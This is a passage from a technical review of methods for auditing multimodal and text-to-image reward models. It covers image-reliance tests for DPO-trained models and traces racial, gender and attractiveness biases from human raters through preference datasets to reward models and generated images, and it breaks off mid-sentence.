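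Researchers measuring a model can avoid the problem of the missing $Z$ terms by comparing two answers under each image and seeing how the gap between them changes. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits a model's preference between two answers into the part it would have without the image and the part the image adds. Suppose the log-odds of the red-fence caption over the blue-fence one are 1.8 without the photograph and 2.0 with it. The model prefers the true caption, but the photograph accounts for only 0.2 of that preference.

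Feng and colleagues also compared LLaVA's internal representations of 200 images with those of copies whose key content they had masked. The two sets largely overlapped, both before and after DPO. This is weak evidence that DPO doesn't make a model more sensitive to images, because the sets can overlap even when each masked image's representation differs clearly from its original's. Their training method adds pairs that contrast each image with its least similar masked copy, as measured by CLIP.

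In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gap between the implicit rewards of a true and a hallucinated answer grows when the model receives extra context. For DPO and two of its variants, the growth was close to zero, and models with more growth hallucinated less. But the extra context was a caption, and the model had the image both with and without it. A model that had already read the image well might gain nothing from the caption, so growth near zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the image.

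DPO can reduce reliance on images in one setting and worsen the balance between image and text in another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports tests in which image and text gave conflicting evidence. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came second. Training with DPO on pairs that favoured the factual answer over the one suggested by a misleading image made the model follow such images less often overall. It slightly weakened the preference for the image when the text came first, but strengthened the preference for the text when the image came first, so an audit would have to test both orders to detect both effects.

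### How to audit a reward for image use

The easiest test is to remove the image and score the same pairs again. If accuracy hardly changes, predicting the labels in that test set doesn't require the image. This result is as much about the test set as about the reward model, and it doesn't show how the model would perform on pairs that do require the image. Auditors should also count how many individual verdicts change, since newly correct and newly incorrect verdicts can cancel out in the average.

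A large change in verdicts is ambiguous as well. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested nine judges with blank images and with images from other questions. Four commercial models changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank, but only 57% when it came from another question. Four open general-purpose models changed 24% and 41%, respectively. On the blank-image test alone, the commercial models would seem to depend on the image about three times as much as the open ones, but that test also partly measures a reaction to having no image at all.

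Removing images from training instead shows what the data can teach without them, and Li and colleagues and the mDPO experiment exposed the problem this way. The two tests can give different results. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning scored zero when grey canvases replaced the test images, so they clearly used the images. But a model trained with a caption of each image added to the prompts earned the same reward, while its score with the image alone rose by only 0.12, compared with 0.32 when trained without captions. Models can also stop using video during reinforcement learning, which *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) examines.

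Swapping in an unrelated image is a crude test of whether the image's content matters, because the new image may fit neither answer. A more precise test edits one detail so that a false statement becomes true. If a chart has a bar at 40 and the answer gives its value as 60, the auditor redraws the bar at 60 and checks whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban take the rate at which verdicts change after such edits and subtract the rate at which they change when the image is only re-encoded. If the verdict changes after 50% of the edits and 4% of the re-encodings, the score is 0.46.

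A high score on this test shows that the judge responds to relevant content, but not that its verdicts are right. A low score could mean that the judge ignores the image or that it missed the edit. To tell these apart, Khanbayov and Kurban keep the image unchanged and check whether the judge scores correct reasoning above a copy with one visual error. On one set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision caught the error every time but still scored 0.00 on the edited images, so an auditor using only the edits would have wrongly concluded that it ignored the image. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

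As POVID shows, a judge can find the inserted errors without using the image if they leave traces in the wording. An auditor should therefore also run this error-detection check without images, where the detection rate should be no better than chance. Khanbayov and Kurban did so for five open models. The highest rate was 64%, and with so few items in some of the datasets, they could not distinguish any of the rates from 50%.

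Changing an answer's wording also tests for shortcuts. As with implicit rewards, a paraphrase that reverses the ranking reveals a preference about wording. A small edit that makes an answer false should lower its score, but the drop may not be because of the image, since "a blue banana" is implausible even without a picture. Repeating the edit test with the image removed shows how much of the drop comes from plausibility alone.

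Editing a caption can change its length as well as its facts, so the edits need checking. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues tried using captions of other images as the rejected answers. Their reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained base model, because it had learned to tell the answers apart by length and style. Editing one fact in the same caption worked much better, but about a third of the edited captions were still roughly 5% shorter than the originals. Trained on the same kind of pairs, a 2-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one developed opposite preferences about length, so a result for one reward model may not hold for another trained on the same data.

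These tests can't replace a trial on the choices the reward model will actually make. Khanbayov and Kurban had judge models choose among candidate answers about charts, where some answers contradicted the image. VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, had the second-highest average score on the image edits but chose a contradicting answer 42% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored far lower on the edits but chose a contradicting answer only 11% of the time.

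## Testing image reward models with matched images and by optimisation

When a reward model ranks two pictures for the same prompt, the ranking must depend on the pictures, but it can depend on features that shouldn't matter, such as the race of the person shown. An auditor can check for this by changing one attribute of a picture and measuring the effect on the score, or by optimising for a higher score and observing how the picture changes. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods.

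The scorers they audited included PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2 and plain CLIP. Another was VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. They used VQAScore only in the scoring test and replaced it in the optimisation test with the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model that runs on top of CLIP and does not use the prompt.

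### Scoring matched images

Matched images show nearly the same scene with people of different perceived race and gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues took theirs from three existing datasets: CausalFace (synthetic faces), SocialCounterfactuals (people at work) and PAIRS (a wider range of settings). They scored the images against prompts such as "a photo of a competent person", "a photo of a dishonest person" and "a photo of a nurse". They compared only scores for the same prompt, so the unknown quantity that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

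They rescaled each reward model's scores on each dataset to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then, for every combination of reward model, dataset and prompt, they fitted the regression

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \rho + \beta_2 \gamma + \beta_3 (\rho \times \gamma) + \epsilon$$

where $s$ is the score, $\rho$ stands for race, $\gamma$ for gender, and $\epsilon$ for whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

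Suppose the average scores for one prompt are 0.30 for White men, 0.10 for Black men, 0.20 for White women and −0.20 for Black women. With White men as the baseline, $\beta_0$ is 0.30, the race term $\beta_1$ is −0.20 and the gender term $\beta_2$ is −0.10. These add up to 0.00, but Black women average −0.20, so the interaction $\beta_3$ is −0.20. The reward model scores Black women lower than the separate race and gender gaps would predict.

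The researchers treated a coefficient as systematic if its p-value was below 0.05. Even if no reward model had any bias, about one coefficient in twenty would pass that threshold by chance, and the researchers tested a great many prompts. Agreement across datasets is therefore better evidence than any single coefficient.

Their other analysis ranks the pictures within each matched set by score and averages the ranks for each race. This can detect a small gap that recurs across sets, but it discards the size of the gap, which matters for penalised training though not for best-of-N selection, which depends only on ranks. Because the rescaling has also removed the original units, a developer who wants to know how far training would carry the bias needs the raw scores as well.

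### What the scores favour

HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest across the datasets, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". PickScore and CLIP showed smaller gaps. VQAScore ranked White subjects above Black subjects for positive prompts and below them for negative ones.

Prompts naming an occupation produced the largest gender gaps, accounting for 27.4 of the 30 widest on average across the reward models. Pictures of each gender tended to score higher for jobs that US employment statistics show are mostly done by that gender. However, pictures of men also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female occupations, while pictures of women did not score higher for majority-male ones. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace, perhaps because details such as a uniform or a hospital ward indicate the job, so gender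 affects the score less.

A reward that reflects who actually does a job can still distort a generator's pictures, because training multiplies the generator's existing odds instead of matching the real proportions. Suppose a generator already shows a woman in 60% of its pictures of some profession, and the reward model scores pictures of women 0.2 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of showing a woman by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so women appear in 92% of the pictures.

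### What imperfect matching could explain

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that pictures in a matched set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or small parts of the background. The pictures could differ in overall quality too. If the software that made a dataset draws White faces more convincingly, a reward model that scores only quality will rank those faces first.

This matters most for what looks like the strongest result, that HPS and ImageReward score images of White subjects higher under negative prompts. The researchers read this as evidence of a built-in demographic preference, since it doesn't depend on what the prompt means. But a difference in picture quality would also produce a gap that stays the same whatever the prompt. Finding the gap in three datasets makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

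A score gap between matched images is harder to attribute to image quality if it changes with the prompt. The pictures stay the same when the prompt changes from "honest" to "dishonest", so their quality can't explain why VQAScore's ranking reverses. Likewise, a better-drawn female face would score higher for "handyman" as well as for "nurse". Auditors who use matched images should therefore score each set against several prompts that ought not to affect the ranking, and measure how the gap changes.

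### Raising the score through the starting noise

The optimisation test needs no matched images. A text-to-image model $G$ turns a prompt $p$ and a block of random noise $\varepsilon$ into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, developed a way to improve the picture by searching for better noise while leaving the generator's weights alone. The search maximises

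$$J(\varepsilon) = K(\varepsilon) + \lambda\, R\big(G(\varepsilon, p), p\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model and $\lambda$ is its weight. In each round the generator makes a picture, the reward model scores it, and the noise moves a small step in the direction that would raise the total fastest:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon + \eta\, \nabla J(\varepsilon)$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. The term $K$ keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise in one respect, its overall length:

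$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1) \log \lVert \varepsilon \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the noise. $K$ is largest when the length of the noise is $\sqrt{d-1}$, or about 128 for a block of 16,384 values. $K$ does not constrain the pattern of the noise, so the search can end at noise that random sampling would almost never produce.

In a simple demonstration by Eyring and colleagues, the reward is the amount of one colour in the picture minus the amounts of the other two. A car in the picture changes colour first, and then the background starts to change. The picture never becomes a solid block of colour, because it still comes from a generator that makes pictures of things. If a real reward model replaces the colour formula, the changes in the picture are a clue to what that model rewards.

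The method depends on one-step image generators because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and over many steps it tends to explode or vanish. An earlier method that worked through 50 steps took about 20 minutes per image, while ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds.

Eyring and colleagues wanted good pictures, so they ran 50 rounds and combined four reward models, which made it harder to exploit the flaws of any one. Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to see those flaws, so they ran 100 rounds with one reward model at a time, on three one-step generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD). Their results probably overstate what ordinary use of ReNO would do. The results also don't predict what training would do, because the search moves towards a peak of the reward, whereas a generator trained under a penalty still samples from a range of pictures.

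Comparisons between reward models also need care. The weight $\lambda$ was 5.0 for HPS and 0.05 for PickScore. Unequal weights make sense because the raw scores are on very different scales, but one reward model may still have influenced the optimisation more strongly than another.

### More sexual images, especially of women

The prompts in the first optimisation experiment described ordinary scenes, such as a full-body photo of a woman riding a bike or a man eating a pizza. Many also specified the person's race. A classifier graded each picture for sexual content before and after optimisation, and any grade above "neutral" counted as sexual.

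PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of sexual images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The largest rise for any pairing of reward model and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α DMD. The paper's examples include people losing clothes and adopting sexualised poses, although the prompts specified neither.

Such classifiers may be quicker to flag women than men in similar clothing. Comparing each picture with its earlier version removes such a bias if it is constant, but not if it grows as more skin shows. The researchers therefore also measured exposed body skin as a share of the whole visible person, including face, hair and clothes. With PickScore, that share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so how the classifier treats women's bodies doesn't explain the whole gap.

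The matched images could not have revealed this fault because they varied race and gender, not clothing. In the optimisation test, the change came from optimising for the reward model's score, so nobody had to specify it beforehand, although someone still had to decide to measure it. The test doesn't identify the cause. The Pick-a-Pic data are one possible cause, because an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in them, but showing this would require retraining PickScore on cleaned data.

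### Faces that turn White

In the second experiment, the prompt did not specify race, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers wanted to start from an image of a doctor of a given race and gender and see whether raising the score changed either one.

Random sampling rarely gave them such a starting point, because the generators seldom produced diverse people for prompts like this. So they made reference pictures with another generator, FLUX.1-dev, using prompts that did specify race and gender. Then they searched for noise that produced a picture similar to the references, as measured by CLIP. The search ran for 200 rounds with the gender in the prompt and 200 more without it. They then ran ReNO from the resulting noise.

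They labelled the generated pictures using the Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP vectors of the portraits in each of eight groups and gave each generated picture the label of the group with the nearest average. Because a synthetic face has no race of its own, "White" and "Black" here describe how CLIP places it.

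After the search, 76.1% of non-White images counted as White with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. Asian subjects, who had ranked lowest with HPS and ImageReward in the scoring test, changed most often, with 93.2% counted as White with HPS and 83.7% with ImageReward. The agreement between the scoring test and the search is encouraging because they used different pictures and generators.

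ImageReward also shifted gender, turning 38.6% of female subjects male but only 9.6% of male subjects female. The true effect may be larger, because eight of the fifteen job descriptions in the supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score* have a slot for "her" or "his", which would have helped to keep gender fixed if those words stayed in the prompts. The direction of the shift isn't the same for every reward. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found that preference-aligned generation made faces younger and more feminine, and that attractiveness raised scores even from the newer HPSv3.

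A general measure of variety could miss all of this, because pictures can differ more in layout and colour while the people in them differ less. When Eyring and colleagues optimised with their four rewards, pictures for the same prompt became less alike, with average similarity falling from 0.770 to 0.712 for SD-Turbo.

### A preference of the reward or a default of the generator?

The second experiment started from unusual noise, which the researchers had searched for because ordinary noise seldom produced the people they wanted. Almost any disturbance might return the generator to its default, and if that default is White, faces would turn White whatever the reward.

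Two controls address this. The first reverses the search by setting $\lambda = -1$, so that it lowers the reward. If any disturbance sends the generator back to its default, lowering the reward should whiten faces about as much as raising it. The second uses a reward called Incompression, which involves no training data. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, separates each block into coarse and fine patterns, and measures how much fine pattern there is.

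The table gives the average share of Asian, Black and Latino subjects who became White, with the three groups weighted equally.

| Reward | Raising the reward | Lowering the reward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 30.4% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.9% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19.9% | 27.4% |
| Incompression | 19.6% | 10.5% |

The default can't fully explain the results for HPS and ImageReward, because raising the reward whitened faces far more often than lowering it, and about four times as often as Incompression did. With HPS, 99.1% of White subjects stayed White when the search raised the score, compared with only 69.3% when the search lowered it. The difference for CLIP is smaller but in the same direction.

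PickScore appears no worse on race than a formula that measures texture. Optimising for it turned 21.0% of non-White subjects White, but it also turned 16.1% of White subjects Black, and reversing it made little difference. This makes PickScore a useful control. It was trained on human choices and drastically changed people's clothes and poses in the other experiment, so strong optimisation towards preferred pictures doesn't always whiten faces.

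Some drift, around 10% to 30% depending on the scorer, remains even when the search lowers the reward. The generator's default or errors in the labels may account for it. Either way, the full 89.2% can't be attributed to a preference in HPS.

Incompression is a weaker control than it looks, because adding or removing fine texture may leave the layout of a picture unchanged, and the generator then has little opportunity to return to its default. The paper also describes this reward inconsistently. According to the main text it maximises fine detail, but the formula in the supplement is one minus the amount of fine detail, so maximising it would smooth the picture. The conclusion holds either way, since the drift was 19.6% in one direction and 10.5% in the other, both far below the drift under HPS and ImageReward. A better control would move the noise just as far in random directions and count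 how many faces change.

The race labels are a bigger worry because they came from CLIP, and HPS and PickScore are also built on CLIP. One version of CLIP helped find the starting noise, and another assigned race before and after optimisation. Optimising for a CLIP-based score could therefore change features that CLIP associates with White faces without changing what a person would see. Two results count against this as the main explanation. ImageReward is built on BLIP and shows nearly the same drift as HPS, while PickScore uses the same size of CLIP as HPS and shows hardly any drift beyond the baseline.

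The starting counts still suggest that something went wrong. The design called for equal numbers of each race, but of 1,800 starting pictures, 1,114 were labelled White and only 78 Latino. Either the search for starting noise often failed or the labels were often wrong, and the counts don't show which. People could settle this by labelling a sample of the pictures without knowing which were made before optimisation and which after.

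Another possible explanation involves both the reward and the generator. If a generator draws White faces better than others, a reward for quality alone would move the search towards them. Reversing the search to lower the reward can't rule this out, because it would favour badly drawn faces. PickScore's result again makes this explanation less likely, since PickScore also rewards quality.

One-step generators may also be a special case. They learn to imitate slower models and produce less varied pictures. Eyring and colleagues measured an average similarity between pictures for the same prompt of 0.770 for SD-Turbo and 0.623 for the 50-step model it imitates. A generator with less variety may have a stronger tendency to produce its default kind of picture.

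*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* (2026) provides evidence from actual training, on the multi-step generators SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training with DPO and GRPO on CLIP-based rewards narrowed the range of race and gender in the pictures. The remedy is to find the directions in the reward model's internal features that correspond to perceived demographics and remove them before computing the score. If $f$ is the feature vector and $u$ is one such direction, with length one, the filtered vector is

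$$f' = f - (f \cdot u)\, u$$

Training on the filtered reward restored most of the lost variety and preserved quality as measured by other reward models. This experiment gives stronger causal evidence than optimising noise does, because it changes the suspected part of the reward and repeats the training. The evidence on quality is weaker, since the other reward models could share the bias.

### When extra detail lowers the score

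Attributes unrelated to people can be tested in a similar way. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested detail in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They had a language model expand short prompts into more detailed ones, generated pictures from both versions, and found that several scorers gave the plainer picture a higher score when judging against the short prompt. They call this a scoring paradox because they consider the more detailed picture better.

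Their explanation starts by splitting the information in a picture $v$ into the part it shares with the prompt $t$ and the rest:

$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)$$

They then approximate the CLIP score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

Extra detail in a picture increases the denominator even when it adds little shared information. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain picture contains 12, of which 3 are shared. The score is $3/\sqrt{48}$, or 0.43. A richer picture with 20 units, 3.5 of them shared, expresses the prompt more fully but scores $3.5/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.39. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP compares the directions of two vectors and nobody measured these quantities.

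The next table shows average scores for pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The last column, from a separate test, shows the share of pairs in which the scorer gave a higher score to a picture from an expanded prompt than to one that a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen.

| Scorer | Short prompt | Expanded prompt | Expanded preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 | 52.8% |
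| BLIP matching score | 0.831 | 0.757 | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 | 75.4% |

The paradox is clear for CLIP and BLIP, weaker for ImageReward, and almost absent for HPS and PickScore, whose average scores barely change. In the paired test, HPS and PickScore even usually scored the richer picture higher. However, the richer pictures in that test came from newer generators than the Pick-a-Pic pictures, which may have raised their scores. When the generator was held fixed, HPS and PickScore did not score pictures higher for the extra detail.

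Whether they should have is less obvious than Ba and colleagues suggest. A user who asks for "a cat" and gets a cat in an ornate library has got things they didn't ask for, and a scorer that measures agreement with the prompt could reasonably deduct points for them. The training labels give the richer picture a perfect score by construction, without any human comparison.

The replacement scorers trained on those labels scored the richer picture higher in 100% of test pairs. They could be responding to quality, or to the look of the newer generators, much as reward models for text learn the style of whichever model wrote the better answers. One of the scorers, the HP model, doesn't use the prompt.

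Optimising a generator against the scorers gave more useful evidence. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to raise its CLIP score made it collapse, and its result on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Training it to raise PickScore added detail but distorted colours, and accuracy on GenEval's colour questions dropped from 0.80 to 0.74. With the HP model as the reward, ten annotators preferred the new pictures to the original generator's 70.9% of the time over 300 prompts. The annotators didn't compare pictures from short and expanded prompts, so it remains untested whether people share the preference behind the paradox.

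## Following a bias from human raters to generated images

Tests on a finished reward model can reveal that it favours certain people, but not where the preference came from. The usual explanation is that raters make biased choices, a reward model learns the bias from the dataset of those choices, and a generator trained on the model's reward then shows the same bias in its images.

Each step from raters to generated images needs different evidence. To find a bias in raters, researchers must vary the attribute while keeping picture quality the same. An auditor looking for the bias in a dataset needs the rejected pictures as well as the chosen ones. A reward model's scores are most informative when compared with those of the same network before preference training, because CLIP has biases of its own. To test whether the bias reaches the generator, researchers need to train the same model on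 rewards that differ only in that bias.

Two studies come closest to following a bias all the way from human raters to generated output. Mannering and colleagues trace a preference for attractive faces. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases into models that generate short videos from text.

### What raters choose

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were real photographs of celebrities, but participants believed that all of them came from an image generator. Some participants ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

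The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set, so that differences between real and generated faces can't affect it. It subtracts the score a participant gave the photograph they had ranked lower from the score they gave the other, so scores of 55 and 70 give a difference of +15. Participants' average differences tended to be above zero, both for people who ranked by fidelity (p = 0.0018) and for people who ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The differences were larger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity seems to weaken the bias without removing it.

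The effect of the wording is the less certain result because it comes from one comparison between two small groups. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already favoured. Ratings from a separate group would have avoided this. The photographs, none of which carried a "blurry" label, could still differ in lighting and pose, which can affect both how good a picture looks and how attractive the person seems.

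The same kind of comparison decides public leaderboards such as LMArena, where users choose between pictures from two unnamed models. These sites turn the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard from their participants' rankings. They matched the less attractive real face in each set against the more attractive generated one, with average ratings of 34 and 68 respectively. Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of the time. When they matched the more attractive real faces against the less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points.

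The attractiveness gap was 34 points in one match and 10 in the other, so the two matches are not symmetric. Attractiveness also doesn't explain the whole result, because among participants who ranked by fidelity, the generated faces stayed 3 points ahead even when the real ones were more attractive. The researchers present the 124 points as a sign that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as an estimate of how distorted they are.

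The choice of raters matters, as does the wording of the question. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct who rated the training pictures for the LAION aesthetic predictor. About 60% of the 428,632 pictures came from an English-language photography contest site, with roughly 200 votes each. Another 34% were generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the rest. Most pictures in these last two groups had only one rater. The predictor's creator gave the three sources equal weight because he liked those results best.

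Taylor and colleagues then scored images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Of 2,289 European paintings, 35 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. None of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas did. The gap fits the raters' likely tastes, but the predictor also scores flat pictures above photographs of objects, and the collections differ in how many of each they hold. Nobody has retrained the predictor on ratings from other people, so the link to these raters is plausible but unproven. Developers used the predictor to select pretraining images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, so raters' tastes can influence a generator before any alignment training.

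### What the preference datasets contain

Mannering and colleagues base their evidence for this step on the wording of the raters' instructions, and didn't measure how often attractive faces win in existing datasets. Pick-a-Pic users were told to click the image they personally preferred, while ImageReward's annotators ranked images by fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt. If the wording matters as much as the user study suggests, ImageReward should have the weaker bias. It does, but it also differs from the other reward models in its base network and in how its annotators worked.

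Cai and colleagues examined the raters' choices directly, using Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, the dataset behind HPS v2. They searched both for pictures of people doing one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking, driving or reading, and used vision-language models to label the gender and ethnicity of the people shown. This left 28,783 comparisons from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

The gender comparison used only pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, raters chose men more often for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose women more often for 11 of 18. If raters had no preference and each activity were a coin toss, men would lead in 18 or more of 26 activities about 4% of the time, and women would lead in 11 or more of 18 about 24% of the time. The lean towards men in HPDv2 may therefore be real, while the lean towards women in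 Pick-a-Pic could easily be chance. These counts also don't measure how large the preference was in each activity.

The ethnicity figures are harder to interpret because they depend on which pictures the raters had to choose from. Cai and colleagues describe a strong preference for White people, who made up 43% of the preferred depictions in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But if White people appeared in 43% of all the pictures shown in HPDv2, its raters had no preference, and if they appeared in more, raters chose them less often than expected by chance. A fair test would use pairs showing people of different ethnicities, as the gender analysis did with men and women.

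More seriously, an earlier audit found that Pick-a-Pic contained sexualised images and illegal abuse material that the prompts had not explicitly requested. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, drew ten samples of 1,000 comparisons and kept the picture that the user had preferred in each. Their method, Concept2Concept, runs an object detector on the pictures and counts which labels appear and which appear together. An auditor can then trace an unexpected label back to the picture and its prompt. The dataset's makers had filtered it with a list of keywords, which can't catch harmful content that appears only in the picture. They took the dataset offline after the researchers reported their findings.

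Because this audit kept only the preferred pictures, it shows that training on the dataset could reward such content, but not whether users chose it more often than they rejected it. Illegal material is reason enough to withdraw the data either way. But explaining why PickScore leads to more sexualised pictures would also require knowing how often users preferred the more sexualised picture in a pair.

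### What the reward models learned

Mannering and colleagues tested reward models for attractiveness bias by editing 100 celebrity photographs with a network that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. They edited each photograph four times for each of 40 attributes, varying the strength and direction at random, which gave 16,000 pictures. They then used the reward models to score every picture against the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the score followed the strength of each edit. The models included MPS, a preference model trained on several aspects of quality.

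| Scorer | Strongest correlate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Blond hair | 0.37 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup | −0.33 |

For ImageReward, "attractive" came fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture. Specific captions generally weakened the correlation for the other four preference models but didn't remove it.

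CLIP is the most useful comparison in the table because PickScore and HPSv2.1 started out as versions of it. "Attractive" is not among CLIP's five strongest correlates, so preference training probably created most of the effect. Taylor and colleagues' reconstruction shows that the LAION predictor also learned from people's ratings, although the researchers treat it as a control that didn't learn from human preferences. Its result instead suggests that training on human ratings doesn't always make a scorer favour attractive faces.

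An edit towards "attractive" may also make a face younger or slimmer, or smooth the skin. "Young" and "chubby" also correlated strongly with some of the scores. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, found that PickScore gave heavily blurred photographs of faces higher scores than the originals, so part of its 0.64 could be a preference for smoothness.

Xu's main experiment suggests that results from synthetic pictures may not hold for real photographs. Xu changed only the lightness of the skin in 54 generated faces and 210 real photographs. The LAION predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin on the generated faces, but on the real ones the effect was 6.5 times smaller and in the opposite direction. PickScore mostly gave lower scores when the skin was made either lighter or darker, and changing the background instead lowered them by about as much. On real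 photographs, these two scorers mainly penalised any alteration rather than favouring one skin tone. Race involves much more than skin lightness, and Xu says that the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the racial rankings that Abdel Magid and colleagues found with matched images.

The edits made faces both more and less attractive, so a general penalty for altered pictures can't explain the attractiveness results. A penalty that lowered scores equally in both directions would leave almost no correlation between score and the strength of the edit. But the editing network might produce cleaner pictures in one direction than in the other, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3, which had real photographs in its training data, on two sets of unedited portraits with attractiveness labels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the labels in both sets. This correlation is weaker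 than the one for edited faces, and attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores, but editing artefacts can't have caused it.

Cai and colleagues tested reward models for gender bias. They used FLUX to generate 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, then scored the pictures against a prompt that left out gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". After rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of one, they subtracted the women's average from the men's. The gap was −0.07 for CLIP, a slight preference for women. It was +0.60 for HPSv2.0, −0.10 for HPSv2.1 and −0.12 for PickScore.

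HPSv2.0's bias is consistent with its training data. It was trained on HPDv2, where raters leaned towards men, and it moved a long way from CLIP in that direction. Cai and colleagues also attribute PickScore's preference for women to its training data, but their significance tests don't support this. CLIP already had a slight preference for women before preference training, and neither PickScore nor HPSv2.1 differs reliably from CLIP in its average gender gap (p = 0.41 and 0.62).

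For ethnicity, the bias does not seem to carry over from the human raters to the reward model. White people made up the largest share of the preferred pictures in HPDv2, yet HPSv2.0 gave them the lowest scores of the seven groups. This also conflicts with the matched-image audit, in which HPS ranked White subjects highest. The two tests used different pictures and prompts, and the FLUX pictures were matched only on the words in the prompt. An auditor who relied on just one of the tests could get the direction of the bias wrong.

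### What training does to faces

Mannering and colleagues trained two generators on rewards that favour attractive faces: Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a small face generator with PickScore. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 pictures and used a separate network to estimate how attractive the faces were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimated attractiveness trended upwards for both generators. The face generator also shifted towards younger, more feminine faces and often turned non-White faces White.

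They also used ReNO, which searches for better starting noise, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Before the search, PixArt-α followed the prompt, and the faces had an average attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps towards a higher HPSv2.1 score, that score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348, but average attractiveness had also risen to 0.87, contrary to the prompt. In a smaller run with three different prompts, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male.

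The result with the "unattractive" prompt is the most convincing of these, because a reward that only improved agreement with the prompt should have had the opposite effect. Still, every run used a reward known to favour attractive faces. Training also removed visual flaws, and the network that estimates attractiveness may rate clean pictures higher. Repeating the training with ImageReward or CLIP would show how much of the change comes from the preference for attractiveness.

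### Gender in generated videos

Cai and colleagues did compare different rewards on one generator. They trained separate copies of VCM-VC2, a faster version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2, with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. They generated videos of the 42 activities from prompts that named an ethnicity but not a gender. Three vision-language models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and the final labels were set by majority vote. On a sample of 400 videos, these labels agreed well with people's judgements for gender (a correlation of 0.89) and less well for ethnicity (0.73).

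Their gender measure is

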